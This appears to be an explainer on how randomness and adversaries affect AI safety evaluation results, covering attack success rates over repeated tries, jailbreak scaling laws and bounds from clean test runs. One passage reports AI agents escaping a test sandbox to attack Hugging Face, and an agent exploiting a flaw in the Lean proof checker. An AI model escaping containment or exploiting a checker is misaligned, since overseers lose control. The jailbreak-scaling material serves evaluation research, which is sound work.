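# Nondeterministic and adversarial behaviour in AI safety evaluations, and whether reported results overstate safety

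## Choices that a safety evaluation leaves open

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system does harmful things, or could do them, under conditions that a tester sets up. Most current evaluations concern large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and agents, which are language models with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and academic groups run their own. The result is usually a percentage, such as the share of harmful requests that the model complied with.

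That percentage depends on more than the model. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request in one run and answer it fully in the next. An attacker can reword the request and keep trying until time or money runs out. A company that builds a product on the model chooses its own settings, and whoever writes up the test chooses which results to publish. When a report makes these choices without stating them, often testing one attempt under default settings, its figure may be accurate for the test but wrong for actual use. The usual worry is that the figure makes the model look safer than it is, though it can also make the model look less safe.

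### The parts of an evaluation

*AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides the design of a test into deciding what to measure, how to measure it and what the results mean. It also warns that the metrics are proxies. Nobody carries out a biological attack to find out whether a model would help with one, so testers check whether the model can supply accurate laboratory information, or whether people plan faster with it than without it. A poor proxy can make results misleading, and so can the way a test measures a good one.

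A safety evaluation starts with a set of requests or tasks. A refusal test uses requests the model should decline, while a test of dangerous capabilities uses tasks such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, where success indicates danger. The tester gives these to a model in some configuration, meaning everything that stays fixed during the test: the decoding settings, the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text), the reasoning mode (whether the model works through a problem before it answers, and for how long), the tools, and safeguards such as classifiers that block certain inputs or outputs. A judge, who may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether each response counts as harmful, and the tester calculates a rate from these judgements. *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for writing evaluations, has much the same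 building blocks: datasets, agents, tools and scorers.

For attacks on a model's refusals, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, write this down as a pipeline. Given a harmful request $q_i$, the attacker draws a prompt, the model draws a response to the prompt, and the judge returns a score $s_i$, which is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it did not. The attack success rate (ASR) over $K$ requests, with one attempt at each, is the expected value of

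$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i .$$

The one-shot attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that score 1, meaning the attack succeeded, when each request is tried once. If the attacker gets $N$ tries per request, ASR@N is the share of requests with at least one score of 1. Some authors also use "attack success rate" for the share of *attempts* that succeed. Suppose a tester tries 100 requests ten times each, and two of them succeed on half their tries while the rest never do. Then 1% of attempts succeeded, but ASR@10 is 2%.

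### Who settles each choice

Some of a safety evaluation's result depends on chance. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token and the software draws one; the temperature setting controls how random the draw is. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which removes the deliberate randomness. Testers like it because results then mostly repeat, although *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025) found accuracy varying by up to 15% between runs at settings meant to rule variation out. But greedy decoding examines only one of the many outputs the model might have produced. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that attacks which target only that output overestimate robustness. With agents the randomness also accumulates, since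 an early difference in which file the agent opens, or which tool it calls, changes every step that follows.

The attacker chooses the wording and the number of attempts. If an agent reads web pages or e-mail, the attacker may also plant text in that material, which is called prompt injection. A threat model is the tester's statement of who the attacker is, what they know and control, and how much they can spend. Tests often replace the attacker with a static attack set, which is a fixed list of prompts, whereas a real attacker can revise the attack after each response (an adaptive attack). This difference is easy to underrate. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT in great detail, and that users got round its safety measures within a day of its release.

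The deployer, who may or may not be the developer, chooses the system prompt, the reasoning mode, the tools and the safeguards. These choices can make a test overstate or understate the risk. Testing the bare model overstates what a member of the public can extract from a product with a good output classifier, while testing with the classifier on can understate what a customer can extract if they switch it off. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then run on their own machine), the attacker also takes over the deployer's choices.

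The tester chooses the requests, the judge, how many times to repeat the test and which summary to report. The last choice is unusually visible in Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* shows a task with five repeats summarised in two ways, by the mean and by "pass_at_5", which credits the model if it gets at least one of five tries right. The tester then names one of these as the headline metric. By default, Inspect averages over the repeats first and then over the samples, according to the institute's *Best Practices for Evaluations*.

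Evaluators can honestly report the same runs in several ways. Worst-case reporting gives the most harmful outcome that the open choices allow, average-case reporting gives the mean outcome, and best-case reporting gives the safest. If a model refuses a request four times out of five, the worst-case entry is "harmful", the average-case entry is 20% harmful, and the best-case entry is "refused". The pass_at_5 function gives the worst case if the scorer awards a 1 for harmful compliance, and the best case if it awards a 1 for a correct refusal. With the second scorer, a model that refuses one time in five can get full marks.

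The expected result of a single run equals the average over runs, but any particular run may land well above or below it. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) observe that benchmarks for security agents typically report a single run or a mean. They argue that this hides the variance that matters most, because an agent that writes secure code in one run may write vulnerable code in the next. They ask for benchmarks to report worst-case performance, variance and the frequency of security-critical failures alongside the mean.

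### Demonic and angelic choice

Computer scientists faced this problem long before language models. A program is nondeterministic when its text allows more than one next step without specifying which one the machine takes. To call such a program correct, one has to decide which of its possible runs must produce the required result. *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands* (Apt and Olderog, 2023) gives the two standard answers. Under *angelic* nondeterminism, a program is correct if at least one successful run produces the result. Robert Floyd used this reading in 1967 for search problems such as placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The program guesses a row for each queen, and wrong guesses do not count against it. Under *demonic* nondeterminism, which Edsger Dijkstra introduced with his guarded commands in 1975, a program is correct only if all its possible runs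 produce the result.

Apt and Olderog also retell an example of Robin Milner's that applies well to testing. Two vending machines sell tea and coffee. After taking a coin, one lets the customer choose, while the other selects tea or coffee itself, without showing which. A list of everything the machines have ever sold would look the same for both. But if a tester inserts a coin and asks for coffee, the first machine *must* pass the test, while the second only *may* pass it. Likewise, one observed refusal from a language model shows that the model may refuse, whereas the claim that it is safe in anybody's hands means that it must refuse.

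Whether a choice is angelic or demonic depends on whose goal is considered. ASR@N counts an attack as successful if any of N attempts works, which is angelic for the attacker and demonic for the developer. In a safety evaluation the goal is a harmless outcome, so the demonic reading assumes that open choices are resolved towards harm. This reading need not apply to every choice. *A Decision Procedure for Probabilistic Kleene Algebra with Angelic Nondeterminism* (2025) attributes angelic choices to the programmer and demonic choices to an adversarial outside agent. By that division, a deployer who actually locks the safest system prompt in place may count that choice in the system's favour, but not an attacker's choice of a weak wording.

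Neither reading is a statement about probability. Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues (2024), in *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism*, show why with the example of an adversary who tries to match a fair coin flip. If the adversary chooses heads or tails before the flip, the chance of a match is 1/2, however they choose. If they choose after seeing the result, they can make the chance anything from 0 to 1. The second game therefore has a set of possible distributions instead of a single probability of a match, and a guarantee has to hold for all of them. A static attack set is like choosing before the flip, and an adaptive attack is like choosing after it. An average over many wordings, however carefully the tester samples them, therefore does not bound what an attacker can do by keeping only the wordings that work.

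An evaluation contains both random choices and choices left open. *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* (2023) gives a rule for programs with both, which is to add up the random branches weighted by their probabilities and resolve the remaining choices either demonically (the worst case) or angelically (the best case). The difference between the two results measures how much the open choices matter, and it is zero when every choice is random.

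The demonic reading, which demands that a model *never* produce a harmful answer, is too strict to distinguish between models. A model that samples its words freely gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so nearly every model fails. The demand becomes useful once the threat model limits the attacker and the evaluation bounds the probability of a harmful answer instead of requiring that one never occur. Dalrymple and colleagues accept either a proof that covers all inputs or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation as a safety guarantee. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether any input leads to an undesirable output, and finds that random elements in a defence can make such an input harder to find without making the defence robust. A failed attack on a randomised defence is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it appears.

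### At least one success in N attempts

The simplest case combines a persistent attacker with pure chance. Let $p$ be the probability that one attempt at a given request succeeds. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $N$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N .$$

With $p = 0.01$ this comes to 9.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred, and it passes one half at the 69th.

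Feng and colleagues state that the formula assumes attempts are independent and that the success probability $p$ of a given request stays the same from attempt to attempt, though $p$ may differ between requests. Real attacks can break both assumptions. If an attacker learns from refusals, $p$ rises with each attempt and the formula understates the danger. If a provider suspends an account after a few suspicious messages, the attacker gets fewer attempts and the formula overstates the danger. Repeating an identical prompt under greedy decoding is close to making a single attempt, however large $N$ is. $p$ also includes the judge's mistakes, so a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in a hundred would produce that same 63% for a model that never complied.

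The result for a set of requests is the average of the formula's values for each request. Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests. The attack never succeeds on 90 of them, succeeds with probability 0.01 per attempt on 8, and succeeds with probability 0.5 per attempt on 2.

| What the tester reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, if it happens to refuse all ten | 0 / 100 | 0% |
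| One-shot ASR | (8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.5) / 100 | 1.1% |
| ASR@10 | (8 × 0.096 + 2 × 0.999) / 100 | 2.8% |
| ASR@100 | (8 × 0.634 + 2 × 1.000) / 100 | 7.1% |
| The limit as attempts grow | 10 / 100 | 10% |

All five figures describe the same model, and calculation alone cannot determine which one to use. The one-shot figure suits a deployer who expects people to ask once and give up, while ASR@100 suits one who expects somebody to use a script to ask repeatedly. The one-shot figure is an expected value, so a tester who goes through the list once will not observe it exactly. About 23% of such passes would record no successes, 48% would record one and 27% would record two, so two testers could publish 0% and 2% without either making a mistake.

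Putting the average success rate, 1.08%, directly into the formula gives 66% for a hundred attempts, roughly nine times the true 7.1%. This calculation treats all 100 requests as slightly vulnerable, when 90 of them are not vulnerable at all. Extrapolating from a pooled rate to a determined attacker can overstate the danger this much, and detecting the error requires separate results for each request.

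The same unevenness can reverse a comparison as the number of attempts grows. If another model had 3 requests that succeed with probability 0.4 and 97 that never do, its one-shot ASR would be 1.2%, slightly worse than the first model's 1.1%, but its ASR@100 would be 3%, less than half the first model's 7.1%. Feng and colleagues saw such a reversal between two methods of attack on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, where the method that was less successful at one attempt was more successful at fifteen.

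## What a passed test proves, and how failure grows with attempts

No finite number of passed tests can prove that a system never does X, because that claim covers every input and every run. A single failure is enough to disprove it. Edsger Dijkstra made this point about software in 1970, when he wrote that testing shows the presence of bugs but never their absence. A safety evaluation that finds no failures can still support weaker claims. Their strength depends on how many trials the tester ran, how the tester selected them, and how many attempts other people will make later.

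### Safety as a claim about every input

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, put this asymmetry into the language of logic. Take a program $P$, an input $x$ and a number of steps $s$. Anyone can check whether $P$, run on $x$ for $s$ steps, breaks a given rule, because the check always ends. "$P$ is unsafe" means that some input and some number of steps produce a violation:

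$$\exists x\,\exists s\;\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s).$$

"$P$ is unsafe" means $\exists x\,\exists s\,\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)$, which logicians call a $\Sigma_1$ statement, and a single exploit proves it. Its negation, "$P$ is safe", is the $\Pi_1$ statement $\forall x\,\forall s\,\neg\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)$, which no finite number of harmless runs can prove. The same applies to a language model that picks its words at random, if the random seed counts as part of the input.

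Their example is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment through the package registry, the only part with even restricted access to the internet. Roughly 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment beforehand. Those tests may still have been correct, because the agents chained together vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

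Kang and Kim prove that even a very good attacker on the tester's side cannot close the gap in general. Suppose a generator of any quality proposes attacks, a checker runs each one, and the search gives up after a budget that a program can compute. Any exploit the search reports is real, but there are infinitely many unsafe programs for which it reports none. The proof rests on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will halt. A better generator finds more exploits within a given budget, but a failed search looks the same whether no exploit exists or the generator has not reached it yet.

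This theorem concerns only procedures that have to be right about all programs, whereas an evaluator usually cares about one. A real machine also has finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state it can reach. Kang and Kim concede this but answer that a machine with $n$ bits of memory can have $2^n$ states, far too many to check when $n$ runs into the billions. That seems right, but then the obstacle for a real system is the amount of computation needed rather than undecidability.

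Individual programs can also be proved safe without checking their states one by one. The usual method is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start, still holds after every step, and rules out a violation. If a counter starts at 0 and each step adds 2, it will never show 7, because it is always even. Verified software works this way, and Dalrymple and colleagues want similar guarantees for AI. But the guarantee holds only if the proof checker is sound, the underlying theory is consistent, the formal rule captures what people mean by safety, and the system that was proved safe matches the one in use. An OpenAI agent used a flaw in the core of Lean, a widely used proof checker, to derive a falsehood in two ways. For language models, the formal rule is probably the hardest part. A proof might establish that an agent cannot reach a certain network address, but nobody has a definition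 of "harmful answer" precise enough to use in a proof, so evaluators rely on judges.

Kang and Kim count a claim as "assured" only when a derivation of it is available, with no degrees of assurance. By that standard, a system that has passed a million tests is no more assured of being safe than one that has passed a single test. Most decisions do not need a standard this strict. A finite record can support the claim "the model fails in fewer than 1% of trials drawn in this way", and an observed failure does not necessarily refute it. This support depends on the assumption that the trials are independent and come from one distribution, which Kang and Kim object to treating as an axiom. They are right that the assumption needs its own support, and much of the trouble with clean results comes from relying on it without that support.

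### What zero failures support

Suppose every trial fails independently with probability $p$. A run of $n$ trials is then clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With $n=300$ the bound is 0.99%. If the true rate were any higher, a run with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. The obvious estimate, zero failures out of $n$, would put the risk at zero. The approximation $3/n$ is called the rule of three, and the Clopper–Pearson interval extends the exact calculation to runs with some failures. Doctors and engineers have used such bounds for decades. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), medical authors were recommending in 1995 that surgeons and others report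 upper bounds for complications that had not yet occurred, and reliability engineers face the same problem with components that have never failed.

When a test finds no failures, the lower bound on the model's failure rate is zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and getting a useful lower bound for a rare harm can take an enormous number of samples. The upper bound holds only at the chosen confidence level, so a tester who publishes separate 95% bounds for twenty kinds of harm may well have one that is too low.

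What the bound covers also depends on what the tester counted as a trial. If the tester tried 300 different requests once each, the bound applies to one-shot ASR and barely constrains ASR@100. Seeing no successes in those 300 trials is compatible with a true one-shot ASR of 1%. ASR@100 could then be 1%, if one request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do, or 63%, if every request succeeds on 1% of attempts.

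The independence of the prompts is often doubtful as well. Benchmark writers tend to produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse the others from the same template. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction from survey statistics, dividing the number of prompts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average size of a family of similar prompts and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. With families of 25, even a correlation of 0.1 gives a divisor of 3.4. A benchmark of 520 prompts then provides about as much information as 153 independent prompts, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean run rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

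Kaur uses an example from the model card (the developer's published description) of Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic reported that four of 328 held-out prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. This gives a useful estimate of the rate per prompt, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters to them, and it can't be calculated from the published numbers.

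The most important restriction is the last one, that a bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled from. If a model fails on a type of request that makes up a tiny part of the test but most of the real traffic, no number of clean trials on the test distribution bounds its failure rate in real use. Kaur compared two public lists of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The lists therefore do not represent ordinary use, though they were not meant to. The comparison cannot show how closely they resemble what attackers send, because no large public collection of real attacks was available.

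### How far a clean result should shift belief

An upper bound does not tell a decision-maker how much more confident to be. For that, Kaur compares two hypotheses, one in which the model's harm rate is $p_u$ (elevated) and one in which it is a lower rate $p_s$ (acceptable). After a clean run of $n$ independent trials, the odds in favour of the elevated rate should be multiplied by

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n .$$

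This factor limits how much a clean result from a red team, which plays the attacker in a test, can change belief. A value near 1 means the result is barely evidence, and rescoring or repackaging the same observations cannot make the evidence stronger.

A test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, is quite informative about common harms but nearly useless for rare ones. If the question is whether the model produces harm once in 1,000 trials or once in 2,000, seeing no failures multiplies the odds of the higher rate by $(0.999/0.9995)^{520}=0.77$. Someone who gave the higher rate a 50% chance should lower that to 44%. Even if the comparison is between a rate of once in 1,000 and a model that never fails, the factor is 0.59. If the question is instead whether the rate is 1% or 0.5%, the factor is 0.07, which lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%.

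The table gives Kaur's figures for the number of independent clean trials needed. Every row except the second compares the stated harm rate with half that rate.

| What the clean run should achieve | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leave a model at this rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
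| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts at even odds that a model is safe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, needs the bottom row. The largest of the eight evaluation suites that Kaur reviews has 2,100 items, which is enough if the harm rate is 1% but not if it is 0.1%. These harm rates are assumptions, since there are few published estimates for frontier models.

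Kaur also claims that at high harm rates, seeing no failures is stronger evidence than seeing a single failure. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is a bit misleading because both results point in the same direction. With 520 trials and a suspected rate of 1%, we would expect about five failures, so seeing exactly one is also evidence for the lower rate, though weaker than seeing none. At a suspected rate of 0.1%, a single failure does point towards danger, and it is 1.7 times as strong as the evidence from seeing no failures.

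Making a test better at telling unsafe models from acceptable ones helps more than making it longer. The same formula works if $p_u$ and $p_s$ are replaced by the probabilities that a whole red-team campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold, which would take about 4,400 prompts from a passive benchmark at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 85% of the time against acceptable ones, its failure is much weaker evidence of safety. The success rate on unsafe models is the same for both campaigns, so reporting it alone cannot distinguish them. Both probabilities are hard to measure, the second more so. Estimating the first requires a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and Kaur finds that almost no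 laboratory reports how often its procedure succeeds on one.

An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial by this standard, because the messages are neither independent nor alike. Counting them as a hundred trials in the rule of three would make the model look far safer than the evidence supports.

### Where the power law comes from

When some attacks succeed, a tester can try to estimate how the number of successes will grow with the number of attempts allowed. Much of the current work on this builds on *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). Its attacker sees only the model's outputs and resubmits a harmful request with small random changes until one version works or the attempts run out. With up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests, the attack's success rate (ASR@10,000) was 78% against Anthropic's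 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% against OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the researchers sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet each request once, in plain wording, the rate was 0.6%. They reviewed flagged responses by hand to remove the judge's false positives.

Plotted on logarithmic axes, the results for many models fell close to a straight line:

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N)\approx c\,N^{-b}.$$

Once ASR@N is high, the left-hand side nearly equals the share of requests that have not yet been broken. The equation is a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks that share by the same factor. With $b=0.3$, for example, making ten times as many attempts halves the share.

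Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that this power law appears only in the average across requests. For any single request with success probability $p$ per attempt, the chance that all $N$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^N$, which falls exponentially and therefore much faster than a power law. They checked the same data request by request and found this exponential fall.

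Suppose an attacker makes $N$ attempts at each request, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, which varies between requests. Requests with $p$ well above $1/N$ will almost certainly be broken, and those with $p$ well below $1/N$ almost certainly will not. The share that survives is therefore roughly the share with $p$ below $1/N$. If the share of requests with $p$ below a small value $x$ is proportional to $x^b$, the surviving share is roughly proportional to $N^{-b}$. Each request's chance of surviving falls exponentially with $N$, but the average falls more slowly because the requests that remain are harder to break.

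If the per-attempt success probabilities $p$ in a test set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that a request survives $N$ attempts is exactly $1/(N+1)$. On average, 10% of requests survive nine attempts and 1% survive 99. A request with $p=0.5$, the middle of the range, has only a 0.2% chance of surviving nine.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this concentration near zero is sufficient for a power law and, under mild conditions, necessary. This result also explains an exception in the original data. The resistance of Meta's Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. Attacks succeeded on all 159 requests within the budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average decline.

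A power law also implies that every request eventually succeeds. If some requests have a success probability of exactly zero, the curve will instead flatten out, as it did at 10% in the example with 90 invulnerable requests. Testing cannot easily distinguish these two cases. If 10,000 independent attempts at a request all fail, the rule of three puts its success probability below about 0.03%, so it could be zero or, say, one in 5,000. Hughes and colleagues suggest that their attack may eventually succeed on any request, but they add that the trend needs to be confirmed at much larger $N$.

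### Forecasting from a small sample

If the curve is regular, a tester can predict the rest of it from the early attempts. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the attack success rate at the full budget (10,000 for text, 7,200 for images and audio), with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low where the final rate was high.

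Feng and colleagues replace the fitted line with a model of the requests themselves. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They keep the assumption of independent attempts with a constant success probability for each request. Averaging $(1-p)^N$ over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests that survive:

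$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^N\big]=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. For large $N$ the second fraction approaches $N^{-\alpha}$, and so

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

The exponent is $\alpha$, the parameter that governs how many requests sit close to zero. A small $\alpha$ means many very hard requests and slow growth. (Feng and colleagues describe this the other way round at one point, but their formula leaves no doubt.)

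To fit the law, the tester makes, say, 100 attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the whole set of counts most probable. This is better than using a separately calculated success rate for each request, which would treat a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. The Beta fit allows for the possibility that such a request could have a success probability of, say, 0.2%.

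The most accurate version of the method takes only the exponent from the fit and starts from the measured ASR at the small budget $n$:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose ASR@100 is 60% and $\alpha$ is 0.3. The forecast success rate is then 80% at 1,000 attempts and reaches 95% at about 102,000. If $\alpha$ were 0.6, it would reach 95% at about 3,200. Two models with identical results at 100 attempts can therefore differ by a factor of 32 in the number of attempts needed to reach 95%.

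Feng and colleagues tested the forecasts on twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, predicting ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request. The twelve errors average 1.66 percentage points, although the paper's introduction gives 1.25. The simple method's average error was 12.04 points. The largest forecast error was a prediction of 82.5% where the true value was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low and two were too high, so the errors tended to make the models look safer than they were. With other requests, another attack or another judge, $\alpha$ may change, and the forecast would change with it.

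### The trap model and the drifting exponent

Extrapolating further may expose a deeper problem. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that there is a fixed exponent to find. His model borrows from the physics of particles trapped in a rough landscape, which escape when a random jolt carries them over a barrier. Each request has its own barrier $A$, each random rewording of it adds a further barrier $B$, and one response at temperature $T$ is harmful with probability

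$$p=e^{-A-B/T}.$$

Five numbers describe a model: the average and spread of the request barriers, the average and spread of a parameter that sets how high the rewording barriers tend to be, and the correlation between the request barriers and that parameter. The trap model and the Beta law give different results because their distributions of success probability have different shapes near zero. In the trap model, the success probabilities of requests are approximately log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than any power law would require, so the exponent keeps rising slowly as $N$ grows and never settles.

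Biroli ran the attack on open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For the two main ones, he used 400 requests from AdvBench, first with 100 rewordings and 300 responses to each, then with 10,000 rewordings and one response to each. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at 100 to 1,000 attempts, without levelling off. He then fitted each law to results from up to 100 rewordings and used it to predict the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000. The trap model's predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta law's by a factor of 1.7 on one language model and 1.9 on the other.

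If the exponent rises with the number of attempts, a fixed exponent fitted to early attempts will be too small for later ones. The forecast will then predict that more requests survive than actually do, which makes the model look safer than it is. This would be consistent with the low forecasts for the more vulnerable models in the 2024 data, and with the Beta law's nine low forecasts out of twelve, although neither pattern is proof.

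Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that the attack success rate can switch from slow power-law growth to exponential growth when the attacker adds specially optimised text to the request. They explain that if some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, the share of requests that survive repeated attempts falls as a power law. If the attack is strong enough that even the safest request has some minimum probability of failing on each attempt, that share falls exponentially. For a small Llama model under attack, they estimate that even the safest requests fail about 10% of the time, and at that rate fewer than 1% of requests would survive 50 attempts.

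Biroli replies that any finite list of requests will produce such a switch. Once the budget is large enough to have broken every request but the hardest, that one alone determines the curve, and the curve for a single request always falls exponentially. When he tested random subsets of his 400 requests, the switch came earlier for smaller subsets, as it should if the length of the list causes it.

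On a fixed list of requests, the two explanations are hard to separate because both depend on the success probability of the hardest request. They can be separated by checking whether the switch moves when the list grows. Biroli shows that it does for random rewordings, but his model explicitly excludes attacks that optimise their text step by step, which Halder and colleagues studied. A strong attack of that kind may well raise the minimum success probability for every request, so Biroli's result does not refute theirs. It does mean that a switch seen on a few hundred requests is weak evidence about the model.

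The trap model also calls for caution. Most of the experiments added random noise to the language model's internal representation of the text, which requires access to the weights, though Biroli reports that the structure also held for character-level changes. The main judge was poor. In a blind audit of responses from one model, human readers agreed with only 14% of its harmful flags, compared with 79% of a stricter judge's. The stricter judge flagged 0.3% of responses, while the main one flagged 4.4%. The forecasts held up under both judges, so the shape of the curve seems more trustworthy than its level. Nobody has yet tested the trap model on a frontier system.

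### Rare failures at deployment scale

The laws so far describe what happens when each request on a fixed list is attempted more times. A developer about to release a model must also consider that millions of people will send different queries, a few of which may be much more dangerous than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how dangerous the worst of those queries will be.

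Jones and colleagues first measure, for each test query, the probability $p$ that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than a pass or fail, since two queries that both drew a refusal may have probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion. They then take the highest probabilities and convert each to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, the top end of a distribution takes one of three standard shapes under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate the score that one query in 100,000 would exceed.

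For misuse, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and forecast the worst of up to 90,000 queries from as few as 100. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the remaining forecasts must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

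Most of these probabilities were for one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but ignores every other way of giving the same information. Jones and colleagues therefore sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. In that smaller test, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also tried the method without an attacker, by varying the system prompt and asking multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the predicted maximum probability was 0.05, but multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model would do.

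A bell curve works badly here, although the trap model relies on one. The two studies fit it to different quantities and extrapolate in opposite directions. ASR@N at large $N$ depends on the *hardest* requests, which are the last to succeed, while the worst query in a deployment is by definition the *easiest* to exploit. A distribution that fits one end well may fit the other badly.

The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast required running the larger test. Real deployments involve billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the straight line to continue, but they fitted it to only ten points, so its slope depends heavily on which queries were in the test.

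### Attackers outside the fixed process

Every forecast in this section assumes that later attempts come from the same process as earlier ones. The Beta law keeps each request's success probability constant. The trap model draws every rewording independently from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries resemble test queries, and describe the adversaries in their misuse tests as non-adaptive.

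This assumption fails when an attacker learns from earlier attempts, and the error can be large. Suppose a request succeeds once in 1,000 attempts under random rewording. Any of these laws, fitted correctly, would put the chance of success within 60 attempts at about 6%. But suppose the attacker learns from the first ten refusals what the model is reacting to, and each of the next 50 attempts then has a one in ten chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is now over 99%. The earlier data could not have shown this, because they depend on the rewording process as much as on the model.

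## Experiments that ask the same question many times

The simplest way to measure the effect of chance is to send a model the same request many times, with the same wording and settings, and count how often the answer changes. Because no attempt builds on earlier ones, a harmful answer that appears on the thousandth attempt could have appeared on the first.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

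Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open-weight models 313 plainly worded harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1.0, for a total of more than 15 million responses. A judge model trained for the benchmark scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

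| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
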